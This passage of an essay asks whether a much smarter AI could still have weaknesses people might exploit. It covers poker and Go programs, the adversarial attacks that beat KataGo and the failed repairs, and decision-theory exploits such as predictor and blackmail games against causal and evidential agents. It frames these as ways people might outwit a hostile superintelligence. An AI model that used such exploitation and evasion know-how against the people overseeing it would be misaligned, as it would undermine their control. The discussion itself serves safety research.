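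The theorem refutes the claim that every player must have an exploitable weakness, at least for these games. It also refutes the compensation claim as a general law, since the strongest possible defence in such a game has no offsetting flaw. It doesn't show that any particular strong player has found x*.

In tic-tac-toe, an unexploitable strategy is easy to find. Nothing is hidden from either player, so an optimal strategy needs no randomness. The nine squares allow fewer than 20,000 arrangements of noughts, crosses and blanks, so a program can check them all. Even an opponent who studied a perfect player's games for years could do no better than draw.

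### Poker without a usable flaw

Poker is a harder case because players can't see each other's cards and have to bluff. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015 that plays a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

Cepheus found its strategy by playing against itself. At each decision point, it kept a running total of its regret for each action, which is how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It then chose among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. The computation took 1,579 passes through the whole game and ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

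Bowling and colleagues then calculated Cepheus's exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it, as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes.) They call the game "essentially" solved because a perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off, or about 61 million hands, would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of being behind. Cepheus still makes errors, but they are too small to be an exploitable weakness in practice.

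The calculation also shows why the formula subtracts the value of the game. Under optimal play, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the other player loses that much without making any mistake.

Earlier poker programs had much larger flaws, which their results against strong opponents did not reveal. The table gives the average losses that Bowling and colleagues measured, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

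| Program | Year | Loss to a perfect exploiter | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 1 | 0 |

A poker program can perform well on average and still lose heavily to an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, but a perfect exploiter would have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it, nearly five times the 50 thousandths that professionals commonly hope to win from a weaker player. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better against Cepheus than earlier programs but was far more exploitable, because its designers had used a method that solved a simplified game in fragments and gave no guarantee about worst-case performance.

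But the gap closed, partly because researchers worked on it directly. In 2011 they had learned how to calculate exploitability efficiently for this game, and CFR-BR's designers chose its strategy to be as unexploitable as their simplified version of the game allowed. That strategy was about a third as exploitable as the previous year's Hyperborean, although both did about equally well against Cepheus. The persistence claim turned out to be false for this game, but only after researchers could measure the flaw they were trying to remove.

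### Losing sometimes without being exploitable

An unexploitable player can still lose. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability loses a third of all rounds on average, and even a good opponent can't raise that rate above what a bad one would get.

Fog of War chess is a richer example. Each player sees only the squares that their own pieces occupy or could move to, gets no warning of check, and wins by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program called Obscuro that plays this game. On every move, Obscuro lists the positions consistent with what it has seen, samples up to a few hundred of them, and searches for a strategy that neither side could improve on. It won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill, then beat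 the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

Despite this record, Zhang and Sandholm say that any player, however weak, has some chance of beating it. White can begin by advancing a pawn and then move the queen onto a diagonal that leads to the black king. If Black has replied with a particular pawn move, the diagonal is open and the queen attacks the king, but Black can't see the queen. No single move then protects both the king and the pawn, and if Black guesses wrong, White takes the king on the third move.

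Always guarding the king would be no better, because White could then win the pawn. Zhang and Sandholm think such quick defeats are probably part of optimal play, because a player who takes the right risks will sometimes lose this way. An opponent who had memorised the trap would seldom get to use it. In 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro made the pawn move that the trap requires as Black's first move only 0.9% of the time. It also won 1,000 games in a row against an opponent that moved at random.

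The four losses to the top-ranked player are therefore little evidence of an exploitable weakness. He had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten, and still lost the match by a wide margin. If he had found a weakness he could exploit, he would have won far more often, as the weak program that beat KataGo did.

Nobody has proved that Obscuro is unexploitable. To keep its search manageable, it ignores positions that depend on long chains of reasoning about what each player knows that the other knows, and this shortcut has no worst-case guarantee. Zhang and Sandholm found that its strategies were typically the equivalent of about half a pawn from optimal, but they measured this only within the part of the game that the program had searched. Obscuro also randomizes among at most three candidate moves. This limit made it stronger, since it scored 70% against a version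 without the limit, but it may also make Obscuro easier to predict for an attacker who can practise against a copy. The poker programs show that match results can be a very misleading measure of exploitability. A better test would be to train an attacker specifically against Obscuro.

### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax theorem proves that an optimal strategy exists, but in a large game nobody may be able to compute it. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a program's exact exploitability in a game of that size either; beating KataGo only establishes a minimum. They note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, but KataGo's actual training fell short of that ideal. Humans can't compute perfect play either, so a Go program could be far from optimal and still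 have no flaw that people could find. That would be enough for the immunity claim, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real program will achieve it.

With more than two players, even perfect play may offer no protection. In one such game, each of three players secretly names one of the others. If two name each other, the third pays each of them half a point. Three players who choose at random will break even on average, but if two of them agree beforehand to name each other, the third loses a point every round whatever he does. Von Neumann needed a separate theory of coalitions for such games. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) lists this theory alongside the minimax theorem. A powerful AI facing several opponents could be in the third player's position without any flaw in its reasoning.

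The guarantee also fails when the players' interests partly overlap. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses one point and the other gains one, while if they crash they lose ten each. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other does best to swerve and lose a point. She has made no mistake, but her opponent has profited because she responds sensibly. Threats and blackmail can work the same way, and the best defence may depend on what a player can commit to in advance.

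Some games with infinitely many options have no optimal strategy. For example, if two people each write down a whole number and the larger number wins, any method of choosing a number, even a random one, loses almost every time to an opponent who knows the method and writes a large enough number. Borel's suspicion is correct for this game. Limits on paper and time make any real version of it finite, but the player with more paper may then win because they can write a larger number.

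Outside games, nobody can list all the available actions in advance. Cepheus has no defence against a person who unplugs the computer, because that isn't a move in poker. A more capable system could also find moves that its opponents had not considered, so the lack of fixed rules doesn't necessarily favour humans. An agent can also be exploited outside a contest. If its preferences are inconsistent, a trader might use a money pump, a series of deals that exploits the inconsistency to leave the agent poorer.

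A strategy with this guarantee can win less than one that exploits an opponent's mistakes. Someone who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round. In the poker results, Cepheus won about 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Polaris, less than a tenth of what a perfect exploiter would have won. Obscuro doesn't try to model its opponents either, and Zhang and Sandholm accept that it may do worse against weak players than a program built to exploit them. This is a weakness in the loosest sense, but an opponent can't use it to push the player below the value of the game. Collecting the extra winnings requires departing from the safe strategy, which usually makes the player exploitable by someone else. In a tournament ranked by total winnings,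 a program that took this risk against a weak field could finish ahead of Cepheus while winning almost nothing from Cepheus itself.

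## Superhuman Go programs that much weaker opponents can beat

Match results can hide large weaknesses, as they did for some poker programs. Wang and colleagues looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training an attacker specifically against it. They call the result an adversarial policy, a way of playing that beats one opponent but may not work against others.

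In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying the last empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo learns and chooses its moves

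KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. KataGo learns by self-play, choosing moves for both sides with the help of a search. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates come closer to the actual results. A better network improves the next round of searches, which provide better examples to learn from. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

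The search starts from the current position and follows a line of plausible moves until it reaches a position it has not examined, which the network then evaluates. Each such trip is called a visit. At each step on KataGo's own turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after c, p(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of visits to c so far, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good so far, and the second is larger for plausible moves that the search has visited little. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to find the opponent's best move. When the search has used up its visits, KataGo usually plays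 the move it visited most.

More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 rating points above the world's best player, which implies it would win about 97% of games between them. These figures are extrapolated from chains of matches between programs, but the margin is large.

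There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. In self-play, a program faces an equally strong opponent that profits from its mistakes, so training should expose and remove any easy exploit. Search can also correct the network's misjudgments by looking ahead. Earlier researchers had argued that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer in real games as players get better. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of none who had found the weaknesses that they later found. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too.

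### Two attacks on a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker from random starting weights, using a much smaller network of the same kind as KataGo's. It played against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that loses every game learns little about winning, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

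The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo surrounded. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, ending the game with the attacker ahead because the scattered stones stopped KataGo's area from counting as territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move and predicted a lead of about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86 points once the attacker passed.

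This result depends on how programs score the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them, and KataGo would win. Passing was a real mistake because KataGo had trained under the computer rules, but it shows little about how well KataGo judges a fight. The attack failed once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The researchers wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game against the patched version. But the patch created a new flaw. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, and the patched KataGo had to move when it should have passed.

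Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The attacker sets up a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker gradually encircles the ring and captures it. For much of the game KataGo could save the ring, and the team's Go expert said that someone who had played for only a few months might find the moves to do it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

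This second attacker also beat KataGo without the patch, at every level of search that the researchers tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home equipment. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last position in each where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

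More search helped in easier cases. Of ten decisive positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the attacker adapted when it trained against deeper search. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, the point of no return came about 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 against lighter search, so KataGo had to look further ahead to detect the danger.

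Training the second attacker took just under 14% of the computing power used to build KataGo, though a version that had used only 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The attack still took the equivalent of one high-end graphics processor running for about six years.

### The circle of results and the spread to other programs

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker. A Go novice on the team defeated it, and over a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The attacker therefore seems to win by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by playing better Go.

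Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, and the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People did much better once they understood the idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage that a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have used the same approach to beat several leading programs.

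Finding this weakness was much harder than using it. Three years of public play had not revealed it, and the attacker needed about a million practice games to find it. A skilled person could then learn the method by reading through the attacker's games.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo to resist the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. He spent hours choosing and editing examples by hand. Over the next six months, the original attacker's win rate fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about half as much training as it had already received, and it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

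Tseng and colleagues tested later versions that had trained on more than twice as many attack positions. The original attacker never beat the version from December 2023, but after retraining with 8% as much computing power as the defence used, it won 92% of games. It still won by capturing a ring, with only slight changes to its strategy.

Another attacker exploited a different mistake in what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker arranges the board so that this mistake rescues a group the attacker would otherwise lose. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, so missing information did not cause the mistake. Wu added both kinds of attack to KataGo's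 training positions in February 2024, but another ring attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues' own defence was to repeat the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, they retrained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the new KataGo. Each new defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers if it had at least 16 visits, but the next attacker usually learned to beat it. All the attackers targeted rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a defence against one kind of ring did not reliably work against another. The researchers then trained a new attacker outside the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender.

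They also trained a vision transformer by self-play. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails for large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits the transformer reached the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

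Some of the attacks, including the gift attack, weakened quickly as the defender searched more. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits, after using 26% of the defender's computing power. The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it searched deeply, but Tseng and colleagues beat every version they tested.

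The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how its 2026 networks would perform. Researchers still use the program for analysis. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) treats KataGo's evaluations at 2,000 visits as the correct answers for positions from games that human players submitted for review, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure how tense a position is. Relying on KataGo this way is reasonable if the positions come from ordinary games, where rings are rare and nobody is trying to mislead the program.

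### Why the weakness was there and why it lasted

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If it misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side will attack the ring, and no game will correct the error. The program can end up with a way of evaluating groups that works throughout self-play but fails in positions that self-play never produces.

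Tseng and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination. The programs that fell to the ring attack appear to share the self-play method, and the transformer experiment ruled out the convolutional network as the sole cause. But they accept that the fault could also lie in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They suggest training a Go program against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that aim more directly at unexploitable play. Either would be a good test of the explanation, but they did not try them.

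Too little exploration explains why the weakness existed, but it explains less well why the weakness survived training on many examples of rings. A child who had lost a few games this way would probably learn to look out for rings of any shape. The networks seem to have learned something narrower from each set of examples. Tseng and colleagues treat this failure to generalise as a separate problem from the lack of variety in training.

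Wang and colleagues found traces of the problem inside KataGo's network. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and the other with the ring broken. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two, and training on attack positions changed the same parts. The ring itself therefore seems to trigger the misjudgment, though the researchers think the root cause of the misjudgment may lie elsewhere in the network.

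None of this suggests that KataGo had to acquire the weakness to become strong. A much less trained version, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. One finding does superficially fit the compensation claim. An attack that worked on strong versions of KataGo was less effective against a small, early network. The team's Go expert suspected that the early network couldn't detect the danger either, but made so many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, that some happened to save its stones. If so, KataGo became easier to trap in this way because it had learned not to waste moves. But other attacks beat the early network easily, so it was not safer overall.

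### Whether other game programs have similar flaws

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tried a similar method on Go and chess. They trained their own copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play, and then trained an attacker against it.

Timbers and colleagues also explain why the usual measure of exploitability is not very useful for such games. Suppose a chess program always plays the same move in the same position. If one line of play beats it, an opponent who knows that line can win every time, so by the usual measure the program is as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move. They suggest instead measuring how much training it takes to find the winning line.

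In Go, their attacker learned to beat AlphaZero at every level of search tested, though it needed much more training when AlphaZero searched more. It won by making AlphaZero misjudge how the computer rules would score the final board, so the result is open to the same objection as KataGo's early passing. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the study reported that the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

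In chess, the attacker beat a version of AlphaZero from early in its training but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think it failed against the later versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, though the weakness could instead have disappeared. Their chess program was also fairly weak, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

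*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found mistakes in chess programs without playing against them. People can't tell whether a superhuman program's evaluation of a position is correct, but they can tell when two evaluations contradict each other. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board should not change the evaluation.

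Fluri and colleagues applied checks of this kind to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale, in 0.09% of 200,000 artificial positions. Playing a forced move changed it by that much in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions from real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. Stockfish also failed some of the checks.

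Deeper search reduced the number of contradictions but did not eliminate them. Eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, or about 31 to 47% per doubling. Fluri and colleagues also used a program to search for positions that caused failures, and it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. As with KataGo, testing on ordinary or random positions made the worst case look better than it was.

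These contradictions prove that Leela makes mistakes, but they aren't yet exploitable weaknesses in the sense used here. To exploit them, an opponent would have to repeatedly steer games into the rare positions that Leela misjudges. Fluri and colleagues did not attempt this, and many of their positions were artificial and seldom arise in strong play. Their method is still valuable because it lets people find errors in a program that plays far better than they do.

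### How much the attackers' advantages mattered

KataGo was not robust despite its very high average strength, even though Go seemed well suited to producing robust programs. This is good evidence for the persistence claim, at least for programs that learn as KataGo does. How strongly it counts against the immunity claim depends on what help the attackers had.

People facing a hostile AI might have no frozen copy to practise on. Practising on a similar system may sometimes be enough, since people who had learned the trick against KataGo used it on other programs. But those programs had also learned Go by self-play, and a system built differently might not share the flaw.

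The attackers' program could also lose game after game without consequence while it learned. A group trying to outwit an AI in the real world might get only a few attempts, and the first failure might alert the AI to the plan. More efficient ways of finding weaknesses would reduce the number of trials needed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that looks for situations in which a game-playing program does badly, without training an attacker. Someone still has to test those situations on the program or a copy of it.

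The contest was artificial mainly because KataGo could not learn between games, so it lost to the same strategy hundreds of times. A human champion would have looked for what the defeats had in common after the first few. Wu had to do this for KataGo, and his repair quickly made the original attack far less effective. New versions of the attack still worked, so the ability to learn would not have been enough by itself to protect KataGo, but each new version took more computing power to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is practising, which would remove some of the advantage of playing an opponent that cannot learn.

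The contest favoured KataGo partly because the attacker could only place stones or pass, whereas someone attacking a more general system can choose from far more kinds of input. Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, argued in Scientific American that if nobody can fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of fixing similar problems in chatbots soon. He now describes programs such as KataGo as "typically superhuman".

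KataGo can only play Go, so it cannot examine its own network, investigate why a weak opponent keeps luring it into building rings, or train an attacker against itself to find what it has missed. Wang and colleagues did all of this from outside. A system better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks would also be better at looking for its own weaknesses, and could start before any opponent did.

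## Whether people could find the mistakes of a much smarter system

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence able to study its own defeats would make mistakes. They claim that people should not expect to know beforehand what those mistakes will be, because the system can probably see any flaw that people can see.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient in a domain, relative to an observer, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. The agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong, and instrumentally efficient if the observer can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's aims better than the one it chose.

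The stock market is the main real example of epistemic efficiency. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoys Super Mario. The people selling him the shares have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, the first fund to find out would have bought shares until the price reflected the news. Prices can still be badly wrong, but very few people can say beforehand which shares will move and in which direction. Some occasionally can, such as friends of Yudkowsky and Soares who made money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect the market.

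They also imagine aliens with thousands of years more science than humans, who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. People can be sure that the estimate is not exactly right, but they have no idea whether it is too high or too low. It would be silly, for example, to expect it to be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are very light and the aliens probably forgot about them. If people can think of that, so can the aliens, and they will have allowed for it.

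When the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur looks for what she has missed. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to her but not relative to the chess engine Stockfish, which can find his errors. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, being somewhat better than the observer isn't enough, since a club player can often recognise the blunders of someone who usually beats him. Efficiency requires a gap so large that an observer who thinks he has spotted a mistake should doubt his own analysis.

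An opponent can be certain that a system will make some errors and still be unable to exploit them. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Beyond about ten days, for example, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages. A superintelligence's forecast for a particular afternoon three months away would therefore be unreliable, but nobody could exploit this without knowing whether the forecast was too wet or too dry.

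Heninger and Johnson suggest that parts of human behaviour may also be chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate. That would limit what a superintelligence could do to people, but it would not give people a flaw in the superintelligence to exploit. One reader replied that people already deal with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever happens, and a superintelligence could do the same with unpredictable people.

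### The self-correction argument

The case for expecting a superintelligence to be efficient relative to people has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a person can work out that the system will make a certain error, the system can work it out too.
2. If the system knows that it is about to make an error, it will correct it.
3. Therefore, no person can work out in advance an error that the system will actually make.

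A commenter under the Arbital entry argues that the first premise follows from the definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence is better than humans at tasks such as predicting its own remaining errors, so it must be able to predict any error that humans can.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be better overall without being better every time. An experienced radiologist reads scans far more accurately than a student, but the student occasionally notices a fracture she missed. The argument holds only if the system catches every error that any person could catch, which is a claim about its worst-case performance. Defining superintelligence as outperforming people at nearly all cognitive tasks also leaves room for exceptions, and finding its own faults could be one of them.

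People may also know things that the system does not. An employee who hears about a merger before it is announced can predict a jump in the share price without being smarter than the market, so Arbital's comparison with markets is about predictions from public information. People who had hidden a camera in a warehouse could predict that an AI unaware of the camera would send a robot past it. They would be exploiting the system's ignorance, and they would lose their advantage once the system learned about the camera.

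A more serious difficulty is that people can find flaws without reasoning their way to them. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack on KataGo through practice games. A system that could follow all of its opponents' reasoning would still need to run its own search to find a flaw like this. It might search better than they could, since it would have complete access to itself, but because an opponent needs only one weak spot, the system would have to find every one that an opponent could reach.

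The Go result also shows how the deference people give Carlsen can mislead them. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient and assume that any strange-looking move has a good reason behind it. An amateur who followed the same advice with KataGo in 2021 and saw it leave an encircled ring undefended would have wrongly concluded that the ring was safe.

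### Whether knowing about an error is enough to correct it

Optical illusions are errors that persist even when people know about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at the ends of one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer. But she will say they are equal if asked, so nobody can win money from her by betting on that drawing.

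Someone who knows about an illusion can correct her answer without removing the cause of the mistake, but she might still go wrong if she had to answer in a fraction of a second or did not recognise the illusion in a new form. A constant bias is easy to correct, because a forecaster who learns that her estimates are always 10% too high can lower them accordingly. A flaw that appears only in rare situations is harder to correct, because she has to notice that she is in one. The repaired versions of KataGo had trained on many examples of rings and still misjudged new ones.

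Knowing about a mistake also doesn't help someone who can't act on it. Arbital gives the example of a company whose share price rises when it fires its chief executive. Many investors had known for years that he was a bad choice, but they had no way to profit from replacing him, so he stayed. Anyone who spots a wrong share price can make money by trading, which corrects the price. There is no such mechanism inside a company, and whether an AI would have one depends on how its designers built it.

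Correction takes time as well. The weights of today's language models normally stay fixed until their developers train them again, so a model that recognises a flaw in itself during a conversation can't remove it from its weights. A system that could rewrite itself could fix flaws sooner, but an opponent could still succeed once by using a flaw the system had never encountered. One success would not make the flaw exploitable in the full sense, but it might be enough in a serious conflict.

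Defining efficiency doesn't show that any real system is efficient. Arbital describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, and does not assume that every odd-looking move by a chess program is a good one.

The self-correction argument is therefore much stronger against some plans than others. Suppose someone claims that an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips would follow a certain plan, but a listener sees within five minutes that another plan would make more. The listener should conclude that the AI would not follow the first plan, or that the second has a drawback he has missed. The same reasoning rules out a villain like Ultron and most of the ideas people come up with in conversation for outwitting a superintelligence. The argument is much weaker against an opponent who has a copy of the system and can test it millions of times.

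### Whether being smarter in every way matters

Another commenter under the Arbital entry objects that very little depends on efficiency. Being epistemically efficient relative to people roughly means being "smarter in every way", while discussions of AI risk are usually about systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter sees no sudden change in the safety problem or the economic value of AI when a system becomes smarter in every way. The only sharp change the commenter sees is in how hard it is for people to do anything useful.

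The reply in the same discussion argues that efficiency is to be expected from enough cognitive power, and that it is a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something obviously foolish. The reply also concedes that the conclusion often requires a weaker assumption than efficiency.

The immunity claim needs the full assumption, at least for the mistakes that people could use, because a system that was smarter than people in most ways might still have a blind spot that they could find. But the commenter is right that a system could be dangerous without being efficient. People who found one weakness in a powerful AI might be unable to reach it in time, or might win one encounter and lose everything else, so there could be reason to worry about superintelligence even if the immunity claim is false.

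The reply is also wrong that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain cannot play superhuman chess. An AI can be superhuman at a game without being efficient at it. KataGo was superhuman at Go on average, but it was not efficient relative to an amateur who had learned the ring attack.

### Casper's Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper grants the intuition behind the self-correction argument, that if a human can see that a choice is bad, a superintelligence ought to see it too. But the system might understand everything its critics say and still disagree that the choice is a mistake. In that case it would have no reason to correct itself.

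The flaws described by his Achilles heel hypothesis are of this kind, because they lie in the principles that an agent uses to make decisions. He sets four conditions for such a flaw. It must be able to enter a system through design or training, persist over time, cause failures in unusual situations, and do little or no harm in ordinary ones. The last condition explains why the flaw could survive in an otherwise very successful system, because ordinary experience would not reveal the flaw to it.

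His main examples come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Causal decision theory recommends the action that will have the best effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. The two nearly always agree, because learning that it had chosen an action with good effects would usually be good news for the agent. They can disagree when someone has predicted what the agent will do.

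Casper describes a game between an agent and Omega, a predictor with access to the agent's source code. The agent has to pick one of two boxes. Before each round, Omega predicts which box the agent will pick and puts a debt of one dollar in that box and 3 dollars in the other. Omega is always right, so the agent loses a dollar every round.

An agent that follows causal decision theory nevertheless expects to win. It reasons that Omega has already filled the boxes and that its choice can't change what is in them. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that Omega predicted box A. Its expected winnings are

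- from box A: −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p
- from box B: 3 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

These always add up to 2, so whatever p is, at least one of the boxes appears to be worth a dollar or more. If the agent thinks both predictions are equally likely, it expects to gain exactly one dollar from either box. Over a hundred rounds, its expected gains add up to at least 100 dollars, but it actually loses 100.

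If Omega predicts the agent correctly with probability q, the agent's average result is 3 − 4q, which is a loss whenever q is above 75%, so Omega doesn't have to be perfect. People would find it very hard to predict a much smarter system that accurately by thinking about it, but they might manage it by running a copy of the system on the same inputs. This attack therefore depends on the same kind of access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo.

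The agent could escape by tossing a coin that nobody can predict. Omega would then be right only half the time, and the agent would gain a dollar a round on average. Randomness protects a player in rock-paper-scissors in the same way. But a causal agent has no reason to prefer the coin, because it calculates that the coin is worth exactly one dollar and the better box is always worth at least that much.

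The agent could also refuse to play. Casper says that it would join the game voluntarily, but this depends on when it has to decide. If the boxes are already in front of it and it can take A, B or neither, it should take a box according to causal decision theory. If it has to decide the day before, it can treat its later choice as a fact about the world and predict that it will pick the losing box. It would then expect to lose one dollar by joining, so a causal agent that understood itself this well would stay away.

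### Exploiting evidential agents, and bets that need no predictor

Evidential decision theory handles Omega's boxes better, since picking either box is bad news, but it is vulnerable to a type of blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market. The AI has invested in a company and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the AI $150 million. A researcher known to be honest, who has read the AI's source code, sends it a demand for money. The researcher sends the demand only if either there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both.

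Suppose the demand is for $100 million. When the message arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing would be evidence that there is one. The evidential agent would rather learn that it has lost $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal and only makes the agent a worthwhile target.

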